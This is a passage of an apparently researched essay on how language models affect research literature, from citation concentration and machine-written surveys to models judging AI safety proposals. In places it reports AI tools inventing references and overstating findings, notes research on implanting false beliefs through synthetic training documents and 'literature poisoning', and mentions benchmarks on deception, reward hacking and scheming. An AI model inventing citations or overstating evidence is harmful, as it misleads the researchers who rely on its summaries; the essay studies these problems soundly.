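To test whether any competent reader would make the same choices, the researchers gave 53 of the prompts to eight experts. The tenth of papers the experts cited most received 18.9% of their citations, close to the 18.7% expected from random choice on those prompts. For the models, that share was 24.5% to 31.9%. The models' citations were just as concentrated when they only had to list papers, as the experts did, instead of writing a review.

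One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. Leaving that person out didn't change the result, but only 12 prompts remained. A bigger problem is that the experts showed almost no consistent preference. The papers they favoured in one half of the prompts were no more popular than the others in the other half. Someone choosing carefully for a general review would surely prefer some of these papers to others. The experts may have thought that nearly any ten would do, or they may not have tried very hard. Either way, near-random choices are a poor standard for judging whether the models chose well. The comparison does show that not every expert automatically shares the models' preference.

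The results also depend on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and the researchers could not distinguish the results from random choice. When a model cites 25 papers, only the five it leaves out can show a preference. The limit is realistic because real reviews have limited space. The results may also depend on the subject, since all the papers came from one area of machine learning outside AI safety.

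### Whether searching helps

A tool that searches can find papers the model doesn't remember, if it can open them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested five AI tools against a published review of 102 articles. None found more than half without a university's journal subscriptions, but two coding agents found far more when they had that access. The tool that cited the most articles included all 18 substantial ones, but only because it cited nearly everything.

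Better search methods also help. Sahu and colleagues found under 20% of a paper's references with ordinary keyword searches and over 80% by also following the bibliographies of the papers they found. But reaching 80% required a list of about 10,000 candidates, and the best list of 20 contained under 10% of the references. A model or a person still has to shorten that list, the step where Alemohammad and colleagues found concentration. Following bibliographies may also favour famous papers, because more bibliographies include them.

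Web search does not seem to make models' citations more critical. Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of GPT-5.1's citations were critical, with or without live web access, compared with a third of the human authors' citations in the same sample. The researchers did not report whether web access led the model to cite less famous papers.

Tools that search can also cite different papers when asked the same question again. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) asked the research tool Asta the same ten questions twice, four days apart, and the lists of cited papers changed noticeably. On whether open access increases citations, Asta cited 38 papers the first time and 29 the second. On the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output, it found 30 relevant papers but cited 40, perhaps because it can also cite papers mentioned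 in the passages it retrieves. Over many searches, this instability might spread attention across more papers, but a user who searches once sees only one list.

The best evidence that AI broadens reading comes from researchers' behavior. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 246 million visits to papers on a preprint site. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023, visitors from Bing shifted toward newer and less-cited papers, relative to visitors from Google. Authors who began using AI to write also cited papers that were about 0.4 years newer on average and had slightly fewer citations.

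These differences are small, and newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The data end in June 2024, before most of today's research tools existed, and Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish cause. But they measured real behaviour, while the laboratory studies measured what models suggest before authors accept or reject the suggestions. A model's bias may shrink considerably if authors check its suggestions, but less if they paste in the list.

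### A search on an alignment question

No one appears to have repeated the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues with alignment papers. Jinadu and colleagues included alignment among their 25 computing topics, and swapping status details changed 27% of the alignment recommendations, the second-lowest rate among those topics.

Suppose a researcher asks a tool whether human feedback makes models sycophantic. The tool finds 30 relevant papers and has room to cite ten. Two lists of ten drawn at random from those 30 would share about three papers. In the distillation experiment, lists from leading models shared about twice as many papers as random lists would. If the same holds here, a researcher who checks the answer with another company's model will see about six of the same ten papers. The second answer will look like independent confirmation, although much of the agreement may come from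 a shared preference about which papers to cite.

The omitted papers could be the ones that limit the claim. A study of one model or one kind of task may look peripheral, like the 3D detection paper, even if it is the only one that found no effect. If such a study appeared as a forum post, a tool that searches an index of academic papers may not find it.

The effect could also be weaker here. The question about sycophancy is much narrower than a general review, so a good model has a clearer basis for choosing between papers. Most alignment research is free to read, so paywalls should matter less than in other fields. The researcher can ask for all 30 papers instead of the best ten, which eliminated the concentration in the distillation experiment.

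## Surveys written with AI and their return to the literature

When a researcher publishes a survey that a model wrote, other tools can retrieve it and later models can train on it. How much this matters depends partly on how many such surveys exist, and the published counts are less certain than they look.

### The growth of reviews

Reviews were multiplying long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In Smyth and Cunningham's data on nearly 17 million journal articles in 23 fields, ordinary papers increased 2.6-fold between 2000 and 2024, while narrative reviews increased 4.4-fold, meta-analyses 29-fold and systematic reviews 40-fold. Reviews' share of papers grew fastest in computer science, art, and agricultural and food sciences, at 4% to 5% a year. Some of the growth in systematic reviews may be relabelling, because Smyth and Cunningham identified them by words in titles and abstracts,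 and "systematic" has become a more attractive label.

Citations give authors a reason to write reviews. Smyth and Cunningham divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, so a score of 1 is average. The table shows the median score for each type of paper. Most medians are below 1 because a few papers receive a large share of all citations.

| Type of paper | 2000–2009 | 2015–2024 |
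|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paper | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Narrative review | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Systematic review | 1.04 | 0.86 |
| Meta-analysis | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Smyth and Cunningham describe the citation advantage of reviews as declining, but it declined only for systematic reviews and meta-analyses. Narrative reviews, which make up most reviews, gained slightly relative to ordinary papers. Smyth and Cunningham suspect that software for producing systematic reviews, which spread from about 2010, led to an oversupply of them. The timing fits, but they didn't test this explanation.

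Language models reduce the effort of producing a review much further. Smyth and Cunningham cite a team that reports using them to reproduce 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that would traditionally have taken about 12 person-years. *Review Articles Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure* (Nazarovets, 2026) argues that descriptive reviews written to a template are the easiest for a model to imitate, while researchers most value reviews that interpret a field and suggest where it should go.

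Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compare the spread of AI-generated surveys to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that it stops working. On arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, they found 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in the title. The number rose every year, and faster after 2022. More than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, appeared in about a month. A growing number of authors posted more than three surveys in a single month with at most one collaborator, and it's hard to see how they could have read enough to write them.

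### What a detection score measures

Few authors explain how they wrote a survey, so researchers estimate the amount of machine-written text from the survey's wording. Smyth and Cunningham used a list of 300 words that models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". They counted these words per 100 words of each abstract and subtracted the field's average for 2020, before ChatGPT. Among the highest-scoring quarter of each field's papers from 2024, the median was 0.98 for reviews and 0.97 for ordinary papers. The gap was clearer within individual fields but still small, with a randomly chosen review outscoring a randomly chosen ordinary paper about 57% of the time. Only narrative reviews scored higher than ordinary papers overall, while systematic reviews and meta-analyses scored lower.

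Another method, called Alpha, uses the adjectives in a group of papers to estimate the machine-written share of the group, without classifying individual papers. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 9% of those written by models. If it appears in 3% of a new group, the machine-written share α satisfies 0.01(1 − α) + 0.09α = 0.03, which gives α = 25%. The actual method finds the share that best fits the frequencies of many adjectives.

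Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, assigns each text a label such as "Unlikely AI" or "Highly Likely AI". Its developers trained the classifier on examples of human and machine writing.

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested both methods on computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022, almost none of which a model could have written. Pangram flagged none of them, but Alpha's estimates of the model-written share were 1.9% for ordinary papers and 13.1% for reviews, presumably because review authors already liked the adjectives that models later overused. They corrected for this. If Alpha's raw estimate for a group of reviews were 35%, the corrected share would be about (0.35 − 0.131)/(1 − 0.131) = 25%, assuming Alpha misses no model-written reviews.

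This casts doubt on Smyth and Cunningham's comparison, because they subtracted the 2020 average for all papers in a field, not for reviews alone. If reviews already contained more of these words in 2020, some or all of the stronger "AI signal" in reviews is just the way people write reviews.

A high score is weak evidence about a single paper. An abstract is short, so one extra "underscores" in 150 words adds 0.67 to Smyth and Cunningham's score, most of the way to the median for their highest-scoring papers. Detectors also can't distinguish a survey written entirely by a model from one that an author wrote in a second language and used a model to improve the English. And the risk of a false accusation depends on an error rate that nobody can check on recent papers. Suppose models wrote 20 of 100 surveys and a detector flags all 20. If it also flags 13% of the other 80, about a third of the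 flagged surveys will be false positives, whereas if it flags 1% of them, only about one survey will be.

A score also can't show whether a survey is right, because both models and people can summarise studies fairly or misread them.

### Reviews compared with other papers

Elazar and Antoniak applied both detectors to arXiv abstracts from 2023 to 2025. They counted position papers, which argue for an opinion, as reviews. Both detectors found more machine-written text in reviews than in other papers, and both found a steep rise:

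| Computer science abstracts | Alpha, 2023 | Alpha, 2025 | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and position papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

The gap between reviews and other papers is probably real, since Pangram also found it and had no false positives on the older abstracts. Its size is less certain. To save money, Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on only 100 papers a month, which works out to roughly 100 reviews a year, so the 43.3% figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

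Many of these authors seem to have used a model mainly for the abstract. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged 58% of the papers, but only 33 of the 65 reviews among them. By that stricter measure, about 26% of reviews and 16% of other papers from 2025 count as machine-written.

### What arXiv changed

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in a notice, *Attention Authors* (2025), that it would consider reviews and position papers for its computer science category only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Authors must send proof of peer review, and arXiv will probably reject papers that arrive without it, according to a passage of the notice quoted by 404 Media. The notice presents this as stricter enforcement of existing rules, but it was a large change in practice because moderators had previously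 accepted these papers at their own discretion, as HKUST Library explains. arXiv's stated reason was that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers with no new results.

Elazar and Antoniak object that most machine-written papers are not reviews. They estimate that in 2025 computer scientists posted 4,783 machine-written reviews and 26,801 other machine-written papers, nearly six times as many. (Multiplying their published percentages by their totals gives somewhat higher numbers but a similar ratio.) They argue that restricting reviews would save arXiv's volunteer moderators very little time.

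This is a good argument about workload, but Elazar and Antoniak could study only the papers that arXiv posted, and those that moderators had already rejected may have included many more reviews. The argument is weaker as a reason not to worry about reviews. A reader may rely on one review instead of a hundred studies, so an error in it can do more damage than an error in an ordinary paper. But ordinary papers also summarise the literature in their introductions, and a model may have written many of those summaries in the other 26,801 papers.

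The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers make up 49% of arXiv's Computers and Society category but 2% of computer vision. Of the topics Elazar and Antoniak examined, "safety research" had the highest share, at 60%. That label comes from an automatic index and doesn't correspond exactly to AI alignment. Still, anyone who writes a careful survey of AI safety may now have to wait months for peer review before posting it on arXiv, and the models it discusses may be out of date by then.

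Peer review doesn't reliably catch invented references, either. AI Frontier's *100 Fake Citations Passed NeurIPS Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found more than 100 invented references in 53 of them, or about 1% of the papers. GPTZero sells detection software, so it has an interest in finding the problem.

arXiv has since added rules that apply to all kinds of papers. In May 2026 it introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit a model's output without checking it. The threshold, according to CERN Courier (2026), is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or comments the model left in the text. This avoids the problem with detection scores, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. There is plenty to check: *Ban for Authors Submitting AI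 Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'* describes a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. A survey that overstates real papers would not meet the threshold.

Since October 2026, each author may submit at most two new papers a month and have at most three active submissions at a time. The cap stops one person from posting four surveys in a month, as some authors in Lin and colleagues' count had done, but four people can still post one each.

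### Invented titles in a survey of AI safety

None of these rules covers surveys that people publish elsewhere, as many in AI safety do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the yearly list of research agendas and their critics, appeared as a forum post and a website. One entry covered AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas. Soon after publication, a commenter who called the listed papers "our actual outputs" reported that all three titles in the entry were invented, including "Learning Representations of Alignment" and "Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment". The links beside the three titles led to real papers with different names.

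The entry also listed a critique that didn't exist, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". Its web address contained "example-critique-neg-tax", apparently a model-generated placeholder. The commenter supplied the correct titles and said it was unclear how many other entries had the same problem.

Arb Research corrected the entry, which now lists the three real papers and no critique. The website version, Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, matches it. When another reader asked how much AI had contributed, Arb Research replied that its team had written the whole review, and it pointed to the methods section. According to that section, models helped collect links, extract details such as titles, sort papers and format the final text. They did one simple task at a time, and people closely checked the results.

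Neither the reply nor the methods section explains where the titles came from. A model could have produced them while extracting details or formatting the list, but that is a guess. A team that went through the links by hand missed them, as did ten friends who reviewed a draft of about 80 pages and any of the 50 specialists approached by Arb Research who took a look. The invented titles sounded like AE Studio's work, and a program that checked for dead links would not have caught them because all three links worked. The person who noticed seems to have been someone whose work was listed.

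Four known errors in about 800 links is a low rate, and Arb Research fixed them. The authors had also been open about their methods and asked readers to report mistakes. Someone who posts a machine-written survey to lengthen a CV has less reason to do any of this.

### One claim over three rounds

Errors in a machine-written survey can spread when other models use it as a source. In the opening section's invented sycophancy studies, one group found that training on polite disagreement helped three small models, and a second found no effect in a larger one. Suppose the second group published its result only in a forum post.

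In the first round, a researcher asks an AI tool for a survey of ways to reduce sycophancy. The tool finds the first study, reads a snippet, and writes, "Training on disagreement reduces sycophancy in language models." The researcher posts the survey online. There is direct evidence for both the overstatement and the posting. Singha Roy and colleagues found that every research tool they tested overstated some of its conclusions, and Elazar and Antoniak's estimates imply that people post thousands of partly machine-written reviews a year. But no one appears to have checked the claims in a sample of those reviews against the studies they cite, and authors may correct many of the overstatements before posting.

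In the second round, a few months later, someone else asks a different tool about sycophancy. Its search returns the original study, the survey, and two papers whose introductions repeat the survey's sentence, but not the forum post. The tool writes that "several studies show" the effect and gives four references, only one of which has data. This is the amplification Greenberg described, except that models are now adding the citations.

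There is less evidence for this round. Models will cite machine-written surveys that researchers give them, as they did in the repeated-rounds experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues. In real searches, however, a new survey with no citations may rank too low for a tool to find it. Lin and colleagues warn that AI-written surveys could begin citing one another, which they call "literature poisoning", but they don't measure whether this happens. They found that any two of ten recent surveys on one topic shared 60% to 70% of their references. This overlap could mean that the surveys' authors used similar models, or that the topic has a standard set of papers that any competent survey would cite. Lin and colleagues had no comparable set of older surveys to distinguish between these explanations.

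The third round is almost entirely inferred. A company trains a new model on web pages that include both the surveys and everything that copied them. A user asks the model whether training on disagreement works, gets a yes that the model produced without searching, and puts that answer in another survey. Slocum and colleagues showed that training on synthetic documents can make a model treat a false claim as true, but it typically took at least 2,000 documents about that one claim, far more than a handful of surveys would supply. An overstatement might need fewer, since it conflicts less with what the model has already learned, but nobody seems to have traced a change in a model's answers about a research finding to machine-written surveys.

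Retrieval is therefore the more immediate concern, because it needs only one document and can work as soon as a search engine has indexed the survey. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's project already contains a shorter version of the loop. Their agents chose alignment experiments after reading a survey that other agents had written, and that survey didn't have to be published first.

The loop can also break at any point. In the second round, a tool that opened the original study would find the words "may" and "small". The model in Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay experiment made overconfident texts more cautious, so repeated rewriting might restore some doubt. But rewriting wouldn't recover the second group's result, which disappeared in the first round. Someone would have to search again, beyond the academic index, to find it.

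The literature on β amyloid shows that people created loops like this without models. Models could make them faster and more common, but we don't know by how much. A research team could measure the second round of such a loop without publishing anything misleading. It would build a private search index of real papers on a disputed claim, ask several AI tools about the claim, then add machine-written surveys to the index and ask again.

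## Language models as judges of safety research

Models already do some of the work at every stage of alignment research. In the project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents search for papers, summarise them in a survey, propose and rank methods, and run the experiments. People still seem to make the larger choices. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed four leading AI companies and saw no sign that any company left its budget or its choice of research directions to agents (cited in Kanke 2026, *rTaste*).

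Whether companies should go further depends on how well models can tell which research questions and proposals are worth pursuing, an ability often called research taste. The best models now do well when a benchmark can score the outcome, but they have so far done little better than chance when the only standard is what experienced researchers think.

### Research that a benchmark can score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. They scored a method on each benchmark by how much it closed the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score. If a model answered honestly 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these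 scores across three to five benchmarks per failure. A geometric mean is zero if any of the scores is zero, so a method that helped against two kinds of jailbreak but not a third scored zero overall. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could train a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt. On all ten failures, their top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

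For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a direct comparison. The agents' best method was the top scorer of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers got no feedback and no second try. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. Most untested methods probably fail the first time, whether people or agents propose them.

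Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But in all 60 runs the agents first read the same survey of human research, so this doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas.

The agents' methods for each failure were very similar, as the opening section described, partly because of the instructions the agents were given. In two extra runs, the agents could use a method only if a model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41, so the scoring model rated the agents' winning methods at least as novel as the human ideas even without the extra requirement.

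An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150. This difference could shift the field toward measurable failures by making them much cheaper to study than anything else. No one seems to have measured such a shift, though, and laboratories could instead spend the savings on research that needs people.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

Much safety research has no benchmark. Researchers have to forecast the risks from systems that don't exist yet, or decide whether a model that said something false intended to deceive. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which proposals for such research experienced people would prefer.

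The team started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to research fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 of the questions. One question was how to anticipate a scheming model's attacks when nobody had designed tests for them.

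Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them read the three proposals and scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not been in that researcher's discussion.

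| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

When judgements of every confidence level were counted, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, both before and after discussion. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for strongly confident judgements after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

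The team recorded the discussions and used a model to sort the causes of disagreement. The most common cause, at 23%, was differing factual expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21% of cases, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

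For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

To estimate how well people would do, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. This matched the correct answer 77% of the time. For 50 of the pairs of proposals, another researcher had scored both, and the match rate for those was 83%.

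The best of 19 models, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The others all scored within the range that random guessing could easily produce, roughly 40% to 60% for 92 pairs. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so Fable 5's top score alone is weak evidence of skill. But its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence of real skill.

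Strong general ability did not guarantee a good score. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the problem is that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt. Both the researchers and the models were instructed not to focus on this, but the models did anyway, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it was right on about 23% of the 18 pairs from the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 rose by 17 percentage points. On a larger set of pairs from different questions, the researchers agreed 79% of the time, so the gap between Fable 5 and people on this kind of pair may be closer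 to ten points than 17.

The human estimate is also for researchers who had discussed the proposals, and the models had no equivalent of that discussion. The human judgements were not especially deep, since the schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. It is safe to conclude that models predict the considered preferences of a few researchers less well than those researchers' colleagues do.

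Judging an argument may be easier for models than judging a proposal. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that no experiment can settle. Most of the index comes from comparing models' ratings of 1,461 arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI risk with researchers' ratings. The rest measures logical consistency and reasoning about decision theory. Random guessing scores 0, and the estimated ceiling is about 91. Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, yet it was near chance on the safety proposals. But Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with one person.

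### Scores based on results and later papers

Expert opinion is a questionable standard for judging research ideas. Kanke cites a study in which expert reviewers rated models' ideas as more novel than humans' ideas, and a follow-up in which the models' advantage disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas. An alternative is to run the experiments and score the results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight research problems, including choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second agent wrote the code in every run. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. The main measure is a multiplier: the computing time used in the best expert attempt, divided by the time the model needed to match its score. If the expert used 20 hours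 on a processor and the model used ten, the multiplier is 2.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts did on average. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, so recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a given result. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear feedback, and they gave each model a problem instead of asking it to find one.

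Kanke gave models more freedom. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked the five. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Other agents then ran the experiments, including those ranked last, and further models assessed the results. The assessors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

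The agents were better at proposing experiments than at choosing between them. Their top choice matched the assessors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. Their predictions were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five plans.

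The agents often had the same ideas. About 44% of the experiments appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the six models had written from the paper alone. For one paper, on faster text generation, all eight agents and teams built on the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the appendix, though that may have been the sensible place to start. Models also judged which experiments were valuable, and two of the three judges were among the six models tested, so these judgments reflect the opinions of similar models.

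*IdeaTaste* measures AI-written research proposals against later papers. Agents based on six models could search papers from before 2026 in four areas of computer science, none of them alignment. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in those areas in 2026. A proposal could match a paper on its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan, and rarer matches counted for more. The researchers also compared the 2026 papers with one another to get a human baseline.

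On average, the proposals reached about 26% of the human level for citing similar literature and 18% for having similar ideas. Groups of agents with assigned topics could cite as diverse a literature as the human community. They often took up the same problems but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Groups up to 17 times the size did not close the gap.

Without assigned topics, the agents repeated one another heavily. In machine-learning systems, agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% for diversity of ideas, compared with 85% for the human papers. When the agents had assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals, their score rose to 53%.

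In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The reviewers' judgements have the same limits as those of Baig's researchers, because no one ran the proposed experiments.

### Weak judgement or inherited consensus

A model trained on a field's papers might prefer whatever those papers treat as settled or promising. None of these tests shows that this happens, and some results count against the simplest version of the idea. A model that had learned the shared opinions of safety researchers should do well on the 92 pairs, because Baig and colleagues chose filters that raised agreement between researchers. Most models did no better than chance, which weak judgement explains more easily. The agents in *IdeaTaste* were also poor at predicting what their fields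 would do next.

Models may still have inherited a consensus from published work, and the ten researchers may have held different views. All ten came from two organisations, a fellowship programme and a research centre, and they may know about ideas and doubts that nobody has written up. Models may also share preferences that no human community holds. Their ideas were similar in Kanke's study and in *IdeaTaste*, and models from different companies tend to cite the same papers.

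The labels could overstate how much researchers agree. Baig and colleagues required strong confidence after a discussion. They didn't discard a pair just because researchers disagreed about it, and about a quarter of their answers conflict with the estimated view of someone else. But if one researcher loves an unusual proposal and a colleague raises serious doubts, both may end up less sure, and the pair will drop out. The remaining pairs would then under-represent the proposals that divide experts, which probably include some of the most valuable ones.

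Baig and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to compare training methods, not as training data. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a developer who keeps the highest-scoring method is still selecting for agreement with ten people. But much of what experienced researchers agree on is probably right, and a model that learned it would be more useful than one that guesses.

### A test on proposals that surveys dismissed

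To tell whether a model's errors come from weak judgement or from a consensus it inherited, a research team would need cases where the consensus was wrong. It could collect pairs of past proposals in which later experiments supported one and not the other. Surveys from the time would have favoured the successful proposal in half of the pairs and the failed one in the rest. The team would then ask models to choose the better proposal in each pair, using only models whose training data ended before the results came out.

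The table shows what three invented judges might score on 100 such pairs.

| Judge | Surveys favoured the better proposal (50 pairs) | Surveys favoured the worse proposal (50 pairs) | All 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Usually follows the surveys | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Judges on the merits, fairly well | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first two judges have the same overall score, so only their separate scores on each half show which one is following the surveys. With 50 pairs in each half, a score would typically vary by about seven percentage points by chance, which is small enough to distinguish the three judges.

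Finding the pairs would be the hard part. Researchers seldom test a proposal that their field has dismissed, and those who do may have unusually good reasons. The study of individual neurons looks like a candidate, but it is too early to mark it as a success because researchers still dispute the recent results in its favour. The team could avoid waiting for the field to settle such questions by copying Kanke's design and testing every proposal, including those that surveys dismiss. This would work for small experiments but not for questions that take years to answer.

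A model that failed on the second half of the pairs might have learned the consensus from surveys, ordinary papers or the people who rated its answers. Finding out which would require something like the experiment of training models with and without reviews, which no one has run yet.

### Five reviewers and one model

Shared judgement matters most when people treat it as several separate opinions. Suppose a researcher sends a good proposal to five funders and needs only one to accept it. Each funder rejects 40% of good proposals. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If all five follow the same model's verdict, and the model rejects good proposals just as often, the chance is 40%.

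Partial reliance also does damage. If each funder follows the model half the time and otherwise judges independently, the chance of five rejections is about 7%:

0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)⁵ + 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.067

The first term covers cases where the model is wrong, and the second covers cases where it is right. Each funder is still wrong 40% of the time, so looking at one funder alone would not reveal the problem.

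The effect depends on how the decisions combine. If five independent judges sat on one panel and decided by majority vote, they would reject the good proposal 32% of the time, not much less than the 40% for a single model. When funders decide separately, independence also makes a bad proposal more likely to be funded. If each funder wrongly accepts it 40% of the time, at least one of five independent funders will accept it 92% of the time. This is tolerable when a failed project wastes a few months, but perhaps not when it wastes a large share of the budget.

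Real models may err in the other direction. Kanke cites research showing that models are strongly biased towards approval when asked whether a proposal is sound. Funders who relied on the same biased model would pay for the same unsound projects. Using models from several companies should help somewhat, though probably less than using independent human reviewers.

We do not know how many funders or research groups consult models about safety proposals, or how often they follow the advice. If METR's findings still hold, agents have little direct control over research agendas at the largest companies. Models' influence is clearest in systems like Chen and colleagues', where agents choose the next experiment. If those agents all prefer one method, other methods go untested, although a high leaderboard score for an alternative can correct that preference.

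### The case for using models anyway

A human reviewer can read only a small part of a large literature, and this limit caused some of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues recorded. A model with a search tool could point out relevant earlier work that one reviewer had missed, or quote a passage that another had misread. If it did this before the reviewers met, they would have more time to discuss their disagreements about what an experiment would find.

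People can also ask a model for evidence against a proposal or the consensus behind it. A funder reviewing a project on sycophancy could ask for studies that found no effect, tests on larger models and criticism on forums, then read the sources. The funder can then use the model to search a wide literature without relying on its assessment of the project. If reviewers record their opinions before seeing the model's answer, their errors will stay mostly independent of each other.

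No one appears to have tested whether such a search improves decisions about safety research. Chen and colleagues' project at least shows that agents can find less conventional methods when required to. But agents don't often question a paper unprompted. In Kanke's study, where the agents chose their own questions, about 66% of the experiments built on the paper and only 24% checked one of its claims.

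## Ways to check and correct a summary of research

No single remedy deals with every distortion. A search plan fixed in advance limits selective citation but doesn't stop a writer from dropping qualifiers such as "may". A program that compares sentences with their sources can't detect that the writer left out a study.

### Search plans fixed in advance

If reviewers register their protocol publicly before they start, readers can compare it with the finished review and see whether the rules changed to exclude an inconvenient study. But *The score after 10 years of registration of systematic review protocols* found a protocol for only 38% of 357 systematic reviews from January 2020 and January 2021.

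Reviewers also depart from their protocols. *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication* (Siebert, Caquelin et al., 2023) compared 97 Cochrane reviews and 97 other reviews with their registered protocols. It found changes to the patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes or types of study in 55% of the Cochrane reviews and 67% of the others. A change can be legitimate, for instance when no trial has measured the planned outcome. But Cochrane reviewers left 43% of the changes they made unreported, and the other reviewers left 96% unreported.

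Cochrane has required authors to report changes since 2008, and its editors have screened new reviews for them since 2013. That probably explains much of the difference, although Cochrane may also attract more careful authors. Registration seems to do little unless someone compares the protocol with the review. No one has shown directly that registration reduces selective citation, but it takes little effort to try. Someone writing an alignment survey could publish a dated post that names the question, the sites to search and what will count as evidence.

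### Reviews that reviewers keep updating

In a living systematic review, reviewers keep searching for new studies after publication and add the important ones as they appear. This should prevent the long delays that Antman and colleagues found in heart attack research, but few teams keep updating their reviews.

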